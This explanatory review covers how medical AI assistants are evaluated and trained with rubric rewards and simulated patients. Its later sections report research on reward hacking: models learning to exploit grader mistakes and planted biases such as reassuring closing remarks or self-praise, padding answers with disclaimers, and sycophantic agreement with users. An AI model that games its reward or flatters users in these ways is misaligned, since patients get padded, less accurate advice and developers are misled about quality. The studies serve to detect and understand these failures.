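Chatbots that take a patient's history before a specialist appointment have made consultations more efficient and care seem better coordinated, according to the AMIE feasibility study's review of earlier work. These benefits are worthwhile, but they don't show whether patients recovered. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot for patients moving from primary care to a specialist. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary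 care*, tested one they had designed with the community it was meant to serve.

*Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with traditional health education for adults with weak bones in a preliminary trial at one hospital. Broken bones are the outcome that matters most in osteoporosis, and a trial would need many patients and probably several years to show a difference in them.

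Google Research's *SymptomAI* has the study design closest to what is needed to test whether better scores mean better patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five experimental assistants, and with this design researchers could check whether the assistant with the best score also had the healthiest users. But Google built the study to compare how well the assistants interview people and work out possible diagnoses, so it doesn't show what happened to those people afterward.

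There are many studies of language models in mental health care, but few measure whether patients improve. *It’s Not Only Attention We Need*, a review of 55 papers on the subject, found four that assessed treatment-related results, and only two of those included people with a diagnosis. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* cites a review of 60 ChatGPT studies, of which 83% had no human participants and three were controlled trials.

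A trial can also make a chatbot look better than it is by comparing it with something dull. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* warns that control groups often get material that is much less engaging than a responsive chatbot, such as minimal education. If the chatbot group reports feeling better, the attention may have helped more than the advice. Comparing two chatbots would largely avoid this problem, and it is also the comparison needed to test whether higher rubric scores lead to better patient outcomes.

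None of these studies compared patient outcomes between two assistants with known, different scores, so none can show whether patients do better with the higher-scoring assistant.

### What developers report instead

Developers have far more data on how people use their assistants than any trial does. They publish some of it, but the published figures are mostly about the assistants' answers rather than what happened to patients.

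Before launching ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had doctors test it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work. The doctors rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, The Decoder reports. At that rate, a doctor who asked ten questions a day would get an answer that failed this standard about once every five working weeks. That may be acceptable if the doctor notices the problem, but the 0.4% includes only problems that the testing doctors noticed. The planted-error studies showed that an otherwise good answer can contain a wrong dose or threshold, and a busy doctor who asked because she didn't know the threshold is poorly placed to spot the error.

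The same product scored 59.0 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional. The two results are compatible because the benchmark is weighted toward hard questions and takes off points for anything missing, while the doctors judged ordinary questions and only had to decide whether the answer was safe and accurate. Because the scores depend so much on the standard used, a hospital manager could reasonably call the product nearly perfect or barely adequate, depending on which one she read.

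OpenAI has also reported that the share of ChatGPT's health responses flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% over two months. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* notes that the flags come from OpenAI's own monitors and that no outside researchers have reviewed the results. The figure usefully covers real conversations, including the vague and badly spelled ones that benchmarks tend to lack. But the percentage alone doesn't show how common flagged responses were. A 71% fall could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, which would mean very different things for users.

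A flag also does not necessarily mean a mistake. The fact-checking program that Farrow and colleagues tested flagged more than half of the unaltered answers it checked. An assistant could reduce its flags by getting more facts right or by making fewer specific claims that a monitor can check. For example, telling a parent to "give the recommended dose" is less likely to be flagged than naming the dose, but it is less useful to the parent.

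OpenAI has not published outcomes for people who use ChatGPT Health, according to *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. According to the article, more than 260 doctors from 60 countries reviewed 600,000 responses, but expert review is not clinical validation.

ChatGPT Health could make such data easier to collect, because users can connect their medical records to it. With users' permission, OpenAI could randomly assign them one of two models with different HealthBench scores and compare their records over the following months. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, so even if a small fraction agreed, the study could be many times larger than the one in Kenya.

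## How are rubrics and software patients used to train health assistants?

Developers have very little data on patient outcomes, so they can't easily train health assistants to improve them. Rubric scores are much easier to produce in large numbers, and several companies now use them as training rewards. Some grade single answers, while others grade whole consultations with software patients.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

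Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a fairly simple version of the method. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model in training writes 16 answers to the same question. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. A grader, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, checks each answer against the rubric.
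3. The verdicts become a number between 0 and 1.
4. Training adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely.

The last step is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). "Policy" is the technical term for the model's way of responding, and "group relative" means that each answer competes only with the other answers to the same question. The reward is

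reward = points of the criteria met ÷ points of all the criteria

HealthBench subtracts points for faults. Gunjal and colleagues instead word their criteria so that an answer earns points for avoiding a fault, and the reward can't fall below 0. They give 1 point for meeting an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a fault.

Here is how this would work for the man with chest pain, using four answers instead of 16. Answers A, B and C are the same as before. Answer D tells him only to take an antacid and says that relief would rule out a heart problem.

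| Answer | Ambulance (1.0) | Explanation (0.7) | Medicines (0.3) | Avoids false reassurance (0.9) | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | not met | not met | met | 0.66 | +0.16 |
| B | not met | met | met | met | 0.66 | +0.16 |
| C | met | met | met | not met | 0.69 | +0.19 |
| D | not met | not met | not met | not met | 0.00 | −0.50 |

The average reward is 0.50, so training makes D less likely and the other three more likely. (GRPO usually also divides each difference by the spread of the group's rewards.) Training encourages B, which leaves the man at home, exactly as much as A. It encourages C most, although C contains the same dangerous reassurance as D. The model learned this bad behavior from the rubric, since the grader made no mistakes.

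Whether an answer becomes more or less likely also depends on the other answers in the group. If D had met all four criteria, the average would have been 0.75, and training would have made A, B and C less likely. A single question changes the model only slightly, but training repeats the process over thousands of questions.

### Adding up verdicts or giving one score

Gunjal and colleagues tried a second way of combining the criteria. The grader reads the whole list, with each criterion labelled by importance, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers convert to a number between 0 and 1. This grader could mark answer C down heavily for its false reassurance, but nobody can see how it weighed the criteria.

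They used both methods to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, which averaged 7.5 criteria each. The single rating worked better overall. It produced a HealthBench score up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on ratings from a grader without a rubric. The rubric's advantage was small when the grader without one could compare each answer with a reference answer.

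GPT-4o mini both assigned the training rewards and graded the test, so the trained model may have learned some of that grader's scoring biases as well as medicine.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested which parts of a rubric mattered. Training with only the essential criteria gave a HealthBench score of 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, and removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. They suggest the pitfalls didn't help because the model writing the rubrics was bad at predicting which mistakes another model would make. Some benefit from the pitfalls may also not have shown up in the scores, since HealthBench's rubrics detect few planted errors.

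### Who writes the training rubrics?

Developers often want more training rubrics than they can afford to have physicians write, so they increasingly have models write them. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two sources by training on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing on 1,000 others:

| What the grader used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
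| Reference answer only | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics worked about as well as physicians' rubrics when the model had a good answer to work from. Without one, they were only 0.3 points better than using a reference answer alone. The paper calls this a significant improvement, which seems too strong a claim for a test of 1,000 conversations.

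Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, had models write rubrics for about 110,000 questions, 27.1% of them medical, in *RubricHub*. Several leading models each propose criteria after reading a sample answer. Another step uses a model to merge the proposals, compare two of the best answers, and add criteria for what makes an excellent answer exceptional. The medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria.

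Li and colleagues first trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B to imitate the highest-scoring answers from a pool written by several models, then trained it further with the rubric scores as rewards. The resulting model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, compared with 46.7 for Alibaba's own chat version and a published 67.2 for GPT-5. The much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 65.1.

These results are impressive, but they suggest that a high HealthBench score requires less medical ability than one might think. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the same two small models scored 58.5 and 48.5, far below GPT-5's 85.7. Both beat GPT-5 on a second medical benchmark, so the training helped beyond HealthBench. Still, a small model can evidently learn to write what medical graders look for without coming close to GPT-5 in general scientific reasoning.

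The style of the rubrics also mattered. When Li and colleagues kept the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* but replaced the rubrics with their own, the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1.

#### Reusing physicians' criteria

A cheaper way to use physicians' judgement is to turn their criteria into general ones that work for many questions. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) at Optum, a US health services company, did this in *Health-SCORE*. They took the HealthBench rubrics for tasks such as summarizing patient records, grouped criteria that expressed the same idea and, with experts' help, reduced them to 29 general ones. For example, criteria about not inventing laboratory results and about preserving the patient's details became part of a general criterion about staying faithful to the evidence.

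For each question, a model first selects the relevant criteria. The reward is the average score over these criteria, where a response gets +1 for meeting a good one, −1 for committing a fault and 0 otherwise. All criteria count equally, so missing an emergency lowers the reward no more than omitting a heading.

Yang and colleagues tested the trained models on other HealthBench conversations, using the physicians' original rubrics. The models did nearly as well as ones trained on a separate physician-written rubric for each conversation. On a Chinese benchmark with different criteria, they also did better than models trained with the study's other rewards, which is stronger evidence that they had learned something general.

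Putting the relevant criteria in the prompt also raised the scores of GPT-5 and other leading models without any training. This could be a real improvement, much as a checklist reminds a surgeon of a step she already knows. But it also means that part of a HealthBench score depends on having information about what the rubrics reward.

#### When only the test is physician-written

A company can truthfully say that its assistant scores well on physician-written rubrics even if no physician read the rubrics used to train it. In that case, physicians helped evaluate the assistant but had no say in what it learned.

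One question in the Scale AI set asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric rewards the smaller dose. If the model that wrote the rubric had copied 780 instead, training would have taught the health assistant to recommend the dangerous dose.

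The scores in the table above can't rule out this kind of damage, because HealthBench often misses wrong doses. Having physicians review a sample of the training criteria would help and would cost far less than having them write every rubric.

There is also a case for keeping the physicians' criteria out of training, because a test is more independent when different people write the training rewards.

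*Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Baichuan on its medical model, describes a compromise in which clinicians choose the best criteria from a model-written list and weight them from −10 to 10. Models then expand this set, and Baichuan uses it to train another model that writes new rubrics during the medical model's training. On 100 cases, these new rubrics matched the clinicians' choices 92.7% of the time. However, GPT-4.1 judged the matches, and two criteria counted as a match if they assessed the same general quality, so a criterion requiring the right drug could match one requiring the wrong drug.

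### Learning from simulated consultations

Training on single answers doesn't teach a model how to take a patient's history. Google's AMIE learned partly from consultations between language models, a method called self-play. One model played a patient from a generated scenario, and AMIE played the doctor. A critic, also a language model, commented on the doctor's performance, and AMIE tried the consultation again. AMIE then learned to imitate the improved conversations, and the improved model produced the next set.

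Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) argue in *ResidencyRL* that imitating good replies one at a time can't teach a model when to stop asking questions and settle on a diagnosis. Newer systems therefore reward the model for what it achieves over several turns or over the whole consultation.

Baichuan-M2 was trained with software patients built from anonymized medical records. Its developers gave each patient a personality and social background, so that someone short of money might resist an expensive treatment. Large models played these patients well but cost too much to run throughout training, while small ones revealed facts without being asked, contradicted their records or ended the conversation at the wrong time. Baichuan therefore split the simulator into three parts, which write the patient's reply, check it against the record and decide when to stop. The reward covers only part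 of a consultation at a time.

Google's ResidencyRL covers the whole consultation. Liévin and colleagues used it to train Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 generated cases. In one, a woman has swollen lips. If the model asks about her medicines, she mentions only "a blood pressure pill". She reveals that it is lisinopril, which caused the swelling, only if the model asks for its name or type.

At the end of the consultation, the model submits a diagnosis and a treatment plan, which Gemini 3.1 Pro grades along with the conversation. The treatment plan determines a third of the main reward and the diagnosis two ninths. The rest covers history-taking, communication, notes and conversational style, and the model loses points for errors such as recommending a dangerous drug. The grader compares the plan with the scenario, so the reward still reflects the quality of care rather than its outcome.

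Board-certified physicians who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 comparisons. Its clearest advantage was in gathering information.

The trained model also did better with software patients it hadn't practised with. On the test Johri and colleagues had used to show how much GPT-4 struggled with interviewing, its accuracy without answer options rose from 58.1% before training to 62.8% after. The gain wasn't statistically significant, so Liévin and colleagues call it a trend, but similar gains on two other sets of cases make it more believable.

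### Taking advantage of a cooperative patient

Training teaches a model to do what works on its simulated patients. If they always answer truthfully, training doesn't reward the model for checking doubtful answers. If they understand every medical term, it doesn't reward using simpler ones. If they never get bored, it rewards asking about every symptom in the textbook.

Many software patients are this cooperative. In *ProMed* (2025), a method for teaching models to ask medical questions, the standard patient answers directly from a complete list of facts. *Doctor-R1* (2025) improves on this by instructing the patient not to reveal everything at once, but the instructions still have the patient disclose the important facts as the conversation goes on. A model trained with such a patient could learn to prolong the conversation instead of asking better questions.

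Liévin and colleagues saw one of these habits develop. Without a penalty for long consultations, their model went through exhaustive lists of symptoms. They added a penalty that starts at 30 turns and grows until turn 40, and the typical consultation then settled at about 23 turns.

A penalty like this can encourage a new shortcut, asking several questions at once to save turns. Oncologists who reviewed the trained model's consultations found that it often did this, and they worried that it would overwhelm someone facing a possible cancer diagnosis. Nobody has shown that the penalty caused this. Software patients were supposed to discourage it by answering only the first question in each message, but in the published conversation with Wendi, the model asks for the name of her pill and how long she has taken it, and she answers both.

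Making software patients less passive is difficult. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes the successor to Baichuan-M2, reports that the earlier simulator became unstable when it played patients who took the initiative. The developers switched to a passive patient, and three quarters of the new training conversations follow a simple question-and-answer pattern.

#### An experiment with psychiatrists

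A Google study comes closest to measuring this problem. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemini model to conduct first interviews with psychiatric patients. It practised on software patients that revealed more when it showed empathy and asked the right questions. Psychiatrists then played the patients in 60 scenarios, each talking to both the trained model and the original without knowing which was which. Other psychiatrists graded the transcripts.

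They scored the trained model higher in 46 of the 60 scenarios, so it had clearly learned more than how to handle software. But when the researchers ran the same 60 scenarios with software patients, the trained model looked much better than it had with psychiatrists. These are the results from the same automated grader, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Psychiatrists as patients | Software patients |
|---|---|---|
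| Trained model's lead over the original | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Typical interview, trained model | 60 turns | 16 turns |
| Typical interview, original model | 8 turns | 8 turns |

Software patients seem to be easier for any model, because the original model also scored 0.10 higher with them. The trained model scored 0.23 higher, and the additional 0.13 is what we would expect if it had adapted to the quirks of the patients it practised with.

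Another possible explanation is that a better interviewer gets more information out of a forthcoming patient. The two settings also used different chat interfaces, and Schmidgall and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the interface from the effect of the patient. A clearer test would be to train two copies of a model, one with cooperative patients and one with reluctant ones, and then test both on people.

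A scenario's gain with software patients also did not predict its gain with psychiatrists. The correlation between the two was only 0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Noise probably explains some of this weak correlation, since each model interviewed a psychiatrist only once per scenario.

The length of the 60-turn interviews is a concern, and one lasted 165 turns. A psychiatrist taking part in a study will keep answering, but a depressed person on a phone may well give up long before the end, and the model's thoroughness would then be of very little use.

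### When the test's criteria are public

HealthBench's conversations and rubrics are public, so anyone can train on them. A developer who trained an assistant on all 5,000 conversations would get a high score that revealed little about how the assistant handles new questions. The same could happen by accident if copies of the rubrics ended up in the model's training text.

Researchers who openly train on HealthBench usually hold out some conversations for testing, as Gunjal et al. and Yang et al. did. *RubricRAG* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, uses HealthBench's hard subset and 300 other conversations for testing and the rest of the public set for training.

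The consensus criteria recur throughout HealthBench, so a model trained on the physicians' rubrics for 4,000 randomly chosen conversations would almost certainly have practised on the same consensus criteria that appear in the 1,000 held back. The remaining criteria would be new to it, but they come from the same group of physicians and reflect the same ideas about what a good answer contains.

This overlap may not matter much in practice. In the Scale AI comparison, the model trained on physicians' rubrics had this advantage and still scored slightly lower than the one trained on model-written rubrics. But the comparison used one small model and 3,500 training conversations, and a company with more computing power could train for much longer.

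Developers differ in how closely their training rewards resemble HealthBench. Optum built its criteria directly from the benchmark's rubrics. Baichuan and Li Auto wrote their own, but both reward a model for meeting long lists of weighted criteria and then report its HealthBench score as a main result. This isn't dishonest, since medical schools also teach what their exams cover. But these models' scores aren't directly comparable with those of models that never trained on rubrics, and a ranking that lists only scores doesn't show which models did.

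A buyer should therefore ask a developer whether it trained on HealthBench conversations, who wrote its training rubrics, and how its assistant scores on criteria that are still private. The last question is the most useful because a developer can't train on criteria it has never seen. However, the habits that score well on public criteria will also score well on private ones if the people who wrote both value the same things.

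## What happens to answers when a model is trained to satisfy a rubric?

A model trained to raise its rubric score writes longer answers that meet more criteria. In several experiments, however, graders who couldn't see the rubric preferred the model's answers from before training. This is partly because graders who score with the rubric make mistakes, and the model learns to gain points from those mistakes. A more accurate grader fixes most of that. But a model can also add content that meets the criteria and still produce a padded answer with more errors.

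### One small model, two graders

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) set out to measure these problems separately. They work at Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues had developed rubric rewards a year earlier. They trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. The model has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Language models had written the rubrics, which came from RubricHub, and the reward was the usual weighted share of criteria met.

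Each subject had two training runs that differed only in the grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong grader was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that costs considerably more to run. Three leading models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which were not used in training, then regraded the answers against the same rubrics. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak grader matched the majority verdict of these three on 83% of criteria and the strong grader on 92%.

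### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had just started to credit. They calculated the point-weighted share of these criteria that all three reference graders rejected. With the weak grader, the share rose from 39% to 65% over the medical run and from 63% to 75% over the science run. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

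The 65% refers only to new credit, not to everything the grader had approved. It would also rise if the model ran out of real improvements to make, because most of the credit that was still new would then be error. But the scores show the same problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reference graders' score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 before training to about 0.38 midway through, then fell to 0.36, while the weak grader's score kept rising to the end.

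Results on HealthBench, which neither run trained on, were similar. The model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper says a quarter, but the scores it lists imply a fifth.) The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Training with the weak grader was therefore still useful, but the improvement stopped partway through, and the training reward didn't show when.

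Larger models had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak grader on 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. The larger models got better scores from the reference graders, but the share of wrongly credited criteria again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

On a separate set of about 3,200 medical verdicts by human experts, the reference graders scored 79.7 to 80.9 on a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect. The strong training grader did just as well, at 80.2, and the weak one scored 76.3. That difference is surprisingly small, given how differently the two training runs turned out. But the experts had judged ordinary answers from older models, whereas training favours whatever answers the grader scores highly, including those it overrates by mistake. A grader that is slightly worse on ordinary answers can therefore be much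 worse as a source of rewards.

#### Three kinds of grading mistake

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit and all three reference graders did not. They had GPT-5.4 explain in one sentence why each mistake happened and sorted the explanations into three patterns. The paper describes the patterns abstractly, so the clinical examples below are invented.

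- Partly met criteria made up 36% of the mistakes. Suppose a criterion requires an answer about a child's diarrhoea to recommend fluids and to describe the signs of dehydration. The answer only recommends fluids, and the grader gives full credit.
- In 35% of cases, the grader credited something the answer never stated. The man with chest pain needs to be told to call an ambulance. The answer explains that his symptoms can mean a heart attack and that heart attacks are emergencies, and the grader supplies the missing instruction itself.
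- Loose matches accounted for the other 29%. A criterion requires a warning that ibuprofen can inflame the stomach lining. The answer mentions that painkillers can have side effects, which is on the right topic but wouldn't make anyone stop taking ibuprofen.

The unstated instruction may be the most dangerous of these in practice, because a grader with the criterion in front of it can infer the instruction, but a patient who hopes he has heartburn may not.

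The grading instructions already allowed a criterion to be marked as met only if every part of it was met, with an exception for lists of examples. Splitting criteria into single requirements, as Dixit and Hosseini did, should remove many of the partial-credit mistakes, but it wouldn't help with the other two patterns.

The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of different kinds of mistakes were almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The model therefore seems to have learned to write more of the kind of answer that graders already tended to pass, rather than discovering a new trick.

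### Planting a bias on purpose

The mistakes in these runs arose by themselves, which makes it hard to tell what the model would have learned without them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by giving the grader a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B, an even smaller model, with two graders. One scored the answer against the rubric from 0 to 1. The other ignored the quality of the answer and checked only for a planted feature, such as a particular closing phrase. The reward was

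reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

An answer that scored 0.5 on the rubric and ended with the right phrase earned 1.0, more than an answer that scored 0.9 without the phrase. The researchers recorded the rubric score and the bonus for the phrase separately, so they could see when the model began to raise the bonus instead of the rubric score.

They tried four biases, each on HealthBench and on a set of general instructions. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. These are the results for the runs that trained on HealthBench:

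| Planted preference | Exploitation began | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Reassuring closing remarks | step 68 | 43.2 |
| Stock phrases, such as "feel free" | step 91 | 44.4 |
| Praise for its own answer | step 460 | 36.1 |
| A fixed format | never | not reported |

The untrained model scored 42.8. The training conversations also came from HealthBench, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the scores themselves. With reassuring remarks or stock phrases, the model missed most of the gain from ordinary rubric training, and with self-praise it scored lower than it had before training.

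Training can only reinforce what the model happens to write, so a grader's bias does no harm until an answer triggers it. Early in training, good answers were about as likely as poor ones to end with a reassuring remark, so these remarks spread along with the good answers. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the model took far longer to pick it up. The model did not pick up the fixed format, which was rare in medical answers, though the researchers think it might have with more training.

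This experiment shows more directly than Mahmoud and colleagues' study that a grader's bias causes the decline, because the runs differed only in the bias. But a real grader is unlikely to award half of full marks for a closing phrase. When the researchers cut the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3, the model still found the stock phrases, but at step 133 instead of step 91. They didn't test a bonus as small as the slight preferences real graders probably have.

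### Better scores for worse answers

Answers could still get worse even if the grader made none of these mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 test questions to compare the untrained model with the one trained on medical questions with the strong grader. The three reference graders preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

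The graders also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities without using the rubric. The last column shows the change when the researchers used HealthBench conversations instead of their own test questions.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
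| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The model's answers grew from roughly 350 words to 950 after training. They covered more of what the question called for, but the graders thought they were worse in every other respect, though only slightly worse in safety. Training with the weak grader lowered the overall rating by about twice as much as training with the stronger one in medicine, and about five times as much in science.

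#### Rubrics mostly reward adding things

The likely reason is that a rubric can't list everything an answer might get wrong, which is also why rubrics miss wrong doses. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from their medical rubrics. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and absence criteria, which include ones such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", carried 8.6%. On HealthBench, which has many criteria with negative points, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%.

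Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. These are about the easiest criteria to meet, because the same sentence fits almost any question. Criteria that required a specific medical fact rose much less, from 21.1% to 33.7%.

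For the man with chest pain, a trained model might add a list of other possible causes, a question about his medicines and a reminder that it can't replace a doctor. Each addition may earn points and none loses any, but together they make the instruction to call an ambulance harder to find.

These figures show only that the changes happened together, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. *ConRub-Med* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It compared runs that only marked each criterion as met or not met with runs that also deducted points for incorrect content. The simpler scoring produced higher training rewards (about 0.79 against 0.75) and longer answers, but a slightly lower average on medical tests (49.3 against 51.5). That fits the explanation, though the difference is small.

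#### Were the answers really worse?

The graders without a rubric were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several mistakes lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable way to judge medical advice, but it builds a preference into their scores that counts against the trained model.

The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, not the share of statements that were wrong. An answer with one or two minor errors earned a 5, and one with three or four earned a 3. A longer answer could therefore score lower even with the same error rate. At one minor error per 20 statements, an answer with 20 statements would earn a 5 and an answer with 60 would earn a 3. Something like this seems to have happened. As the model met more presence criteria on a given question, its answers tended to contain more false statements, but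 the proportion that were false barely changed.

Counting errors is still defensible, because a patient who follows one wrong dose can be harmed even if the other 59 statements in the answer are correct. But someone who thinks a fuller answer is worth an occasional extra mistake could prefer the trained model based on the same answers.

In the repeat studies, graders preferred answers from models that had not been trained on the rubrics, but by different margins. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) at KAIST and Carnegie Mellon University trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same medical rubrics with a different grader. Its answers grew from about 400 words to 1,500. GPT-5.4, working without the rubric, preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only 3.1% of the time, and 7.1% on HealthBench. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026),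 graders from two model families preferred the untrained medical model, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

Mahmoud and colleagues' own result on HealthBench was much milder. Excluding ties, the graders without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 57% of conversations, close to an even split. Answers there had grown by only about two thirds, so the graders had less padding to object to.

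These percentages should be read cautiously, because they can depend heavily on the grading instructions. Ryu and colleagues used Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, then rechecked some of their models with instructions from another study. One model, trained with a modified reward, won 20.7% of comparisons under the first set and 88.6% under the second. They left ordinary rubric training out of this check because it had already done so badly. It might have done badly again, but given such a large difference, the results under the first set alone can't establish how much worse its answers were.

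### Warning signs during training

A developer would like to know when to stop training without paying three leading models to regrade everything. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the trained model's own probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that it might write next. The researchers put the rubric into the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then measured how likely the model considered those same answers with and without the rubric in view:

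gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

The gap is normally negative because the model is less likely to write such an answer when it can't see the rubric. If it gives a word a probability of 0.6 with the rubric and 0.3 without, the difference in natural logarithms is −0.69. If training raises the 0.3 to 0.5, the difference shrinks to −0.18. So a shrinking gap means the model is learning to write what it would write if it knew the criteria, even when it isn't told them.

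The gap kept narrowing until the end of training with the strong grader, but with the weak grader it stopped narrowing midway, within 100 steps of the peak in the reference graders' score. The training reward did not indicate this peak. Across the four main runs, the gap and the reference graders' score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97.

Stopping at the signal would have improved scores only slightly in these runs. On the medical questions with the weak grader, models trained to the end finished 0.45% to 1.81% below the best reference score, depending on their size, while stopping at the signal left them at most 0.13% below it. The signal measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't be used to detect faults in the rubric itself. In the run with the strong grader, the gap was still closing, yet graders without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

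Wang and colleagues had an AI agent read the training records instead. The agent had access to the questions, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the planted bias or the separate rubric score. In the three HealthBench runs where the model exploited a bias, the agent's estimate of when this began was within seven training steps of the researchers' estimate. A simpler monitor that read a fixed sample of the model's reasoning and answers missed the exploitation in all three. The agent did better because it compared early answers with later ones, which can show that a polite closing remark, unremarkable in a single answer, has spread to most of the high-scoring ones.

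### Would a commercial assistant go the same way?

Commercial assistants run on far larger models than these. The grading mistakes persisted at 32 billion parameters, but Mahmoud and colleagues ran the comparison without a rubric only on the smallest model. A more capable model could pad its answers with true statements, which would be less dangerous. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once, so some of the differences between runs could be luck. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its training three times and found the same pattern each time, so luck is unlikely to explain the overall result.

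The rubrics may matter more than the size of the model. The rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' study gave absence criteria about a third of the weight that HealthBench gives them, and no physician wrote them. A model trained on physicians' rubrics might therefore deteriorate less. Wang and colleagues trained on HealthBench conversations, but they didn't check whether graders without the rubric liked the results of the run with no planted bias.

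Most importantly, no patient or clinician compared the answers from before and after training in any of these studies. Model graders may object to length more or less than people do. Having a few dozen clinicians and a few hundred lay readers compare the answers would cost little relative to the training runs and would resolve much of this uncertainty.

Training a model to satisfy a rubric doesn't have to make its answers worse. Physicians preferred Google's ResidencyRL model to its untrained version, and psychiatrists usually scored the trained interviewer higher. But ResidencyRL's reward included penalties that a simple share of criteria met does not, and a model has less room to pad in a consultation than in a single long reply.

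### Compared with flattery

Training on user ratings goes wrong in a similar way, but it tends to reward agreement, while a rubric rewards thoroughness. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five AI assistants consistently favoured users' beliefs over the truth in four kinds of writing task. They also found, from data on which answers people prefer, that people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views and sometimes chose convincing flattery over a correct answer.

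If a man with chest pain believes he has heartburn, training on his ratings would favour an answer that agrees with him. Training on a rubric that penalizes false reassurance would discourage that answer, but it might favour one that doesn't tell him to call an ambulance until the ninth paragraph. The second answer is safer because it at least contains the instruction.

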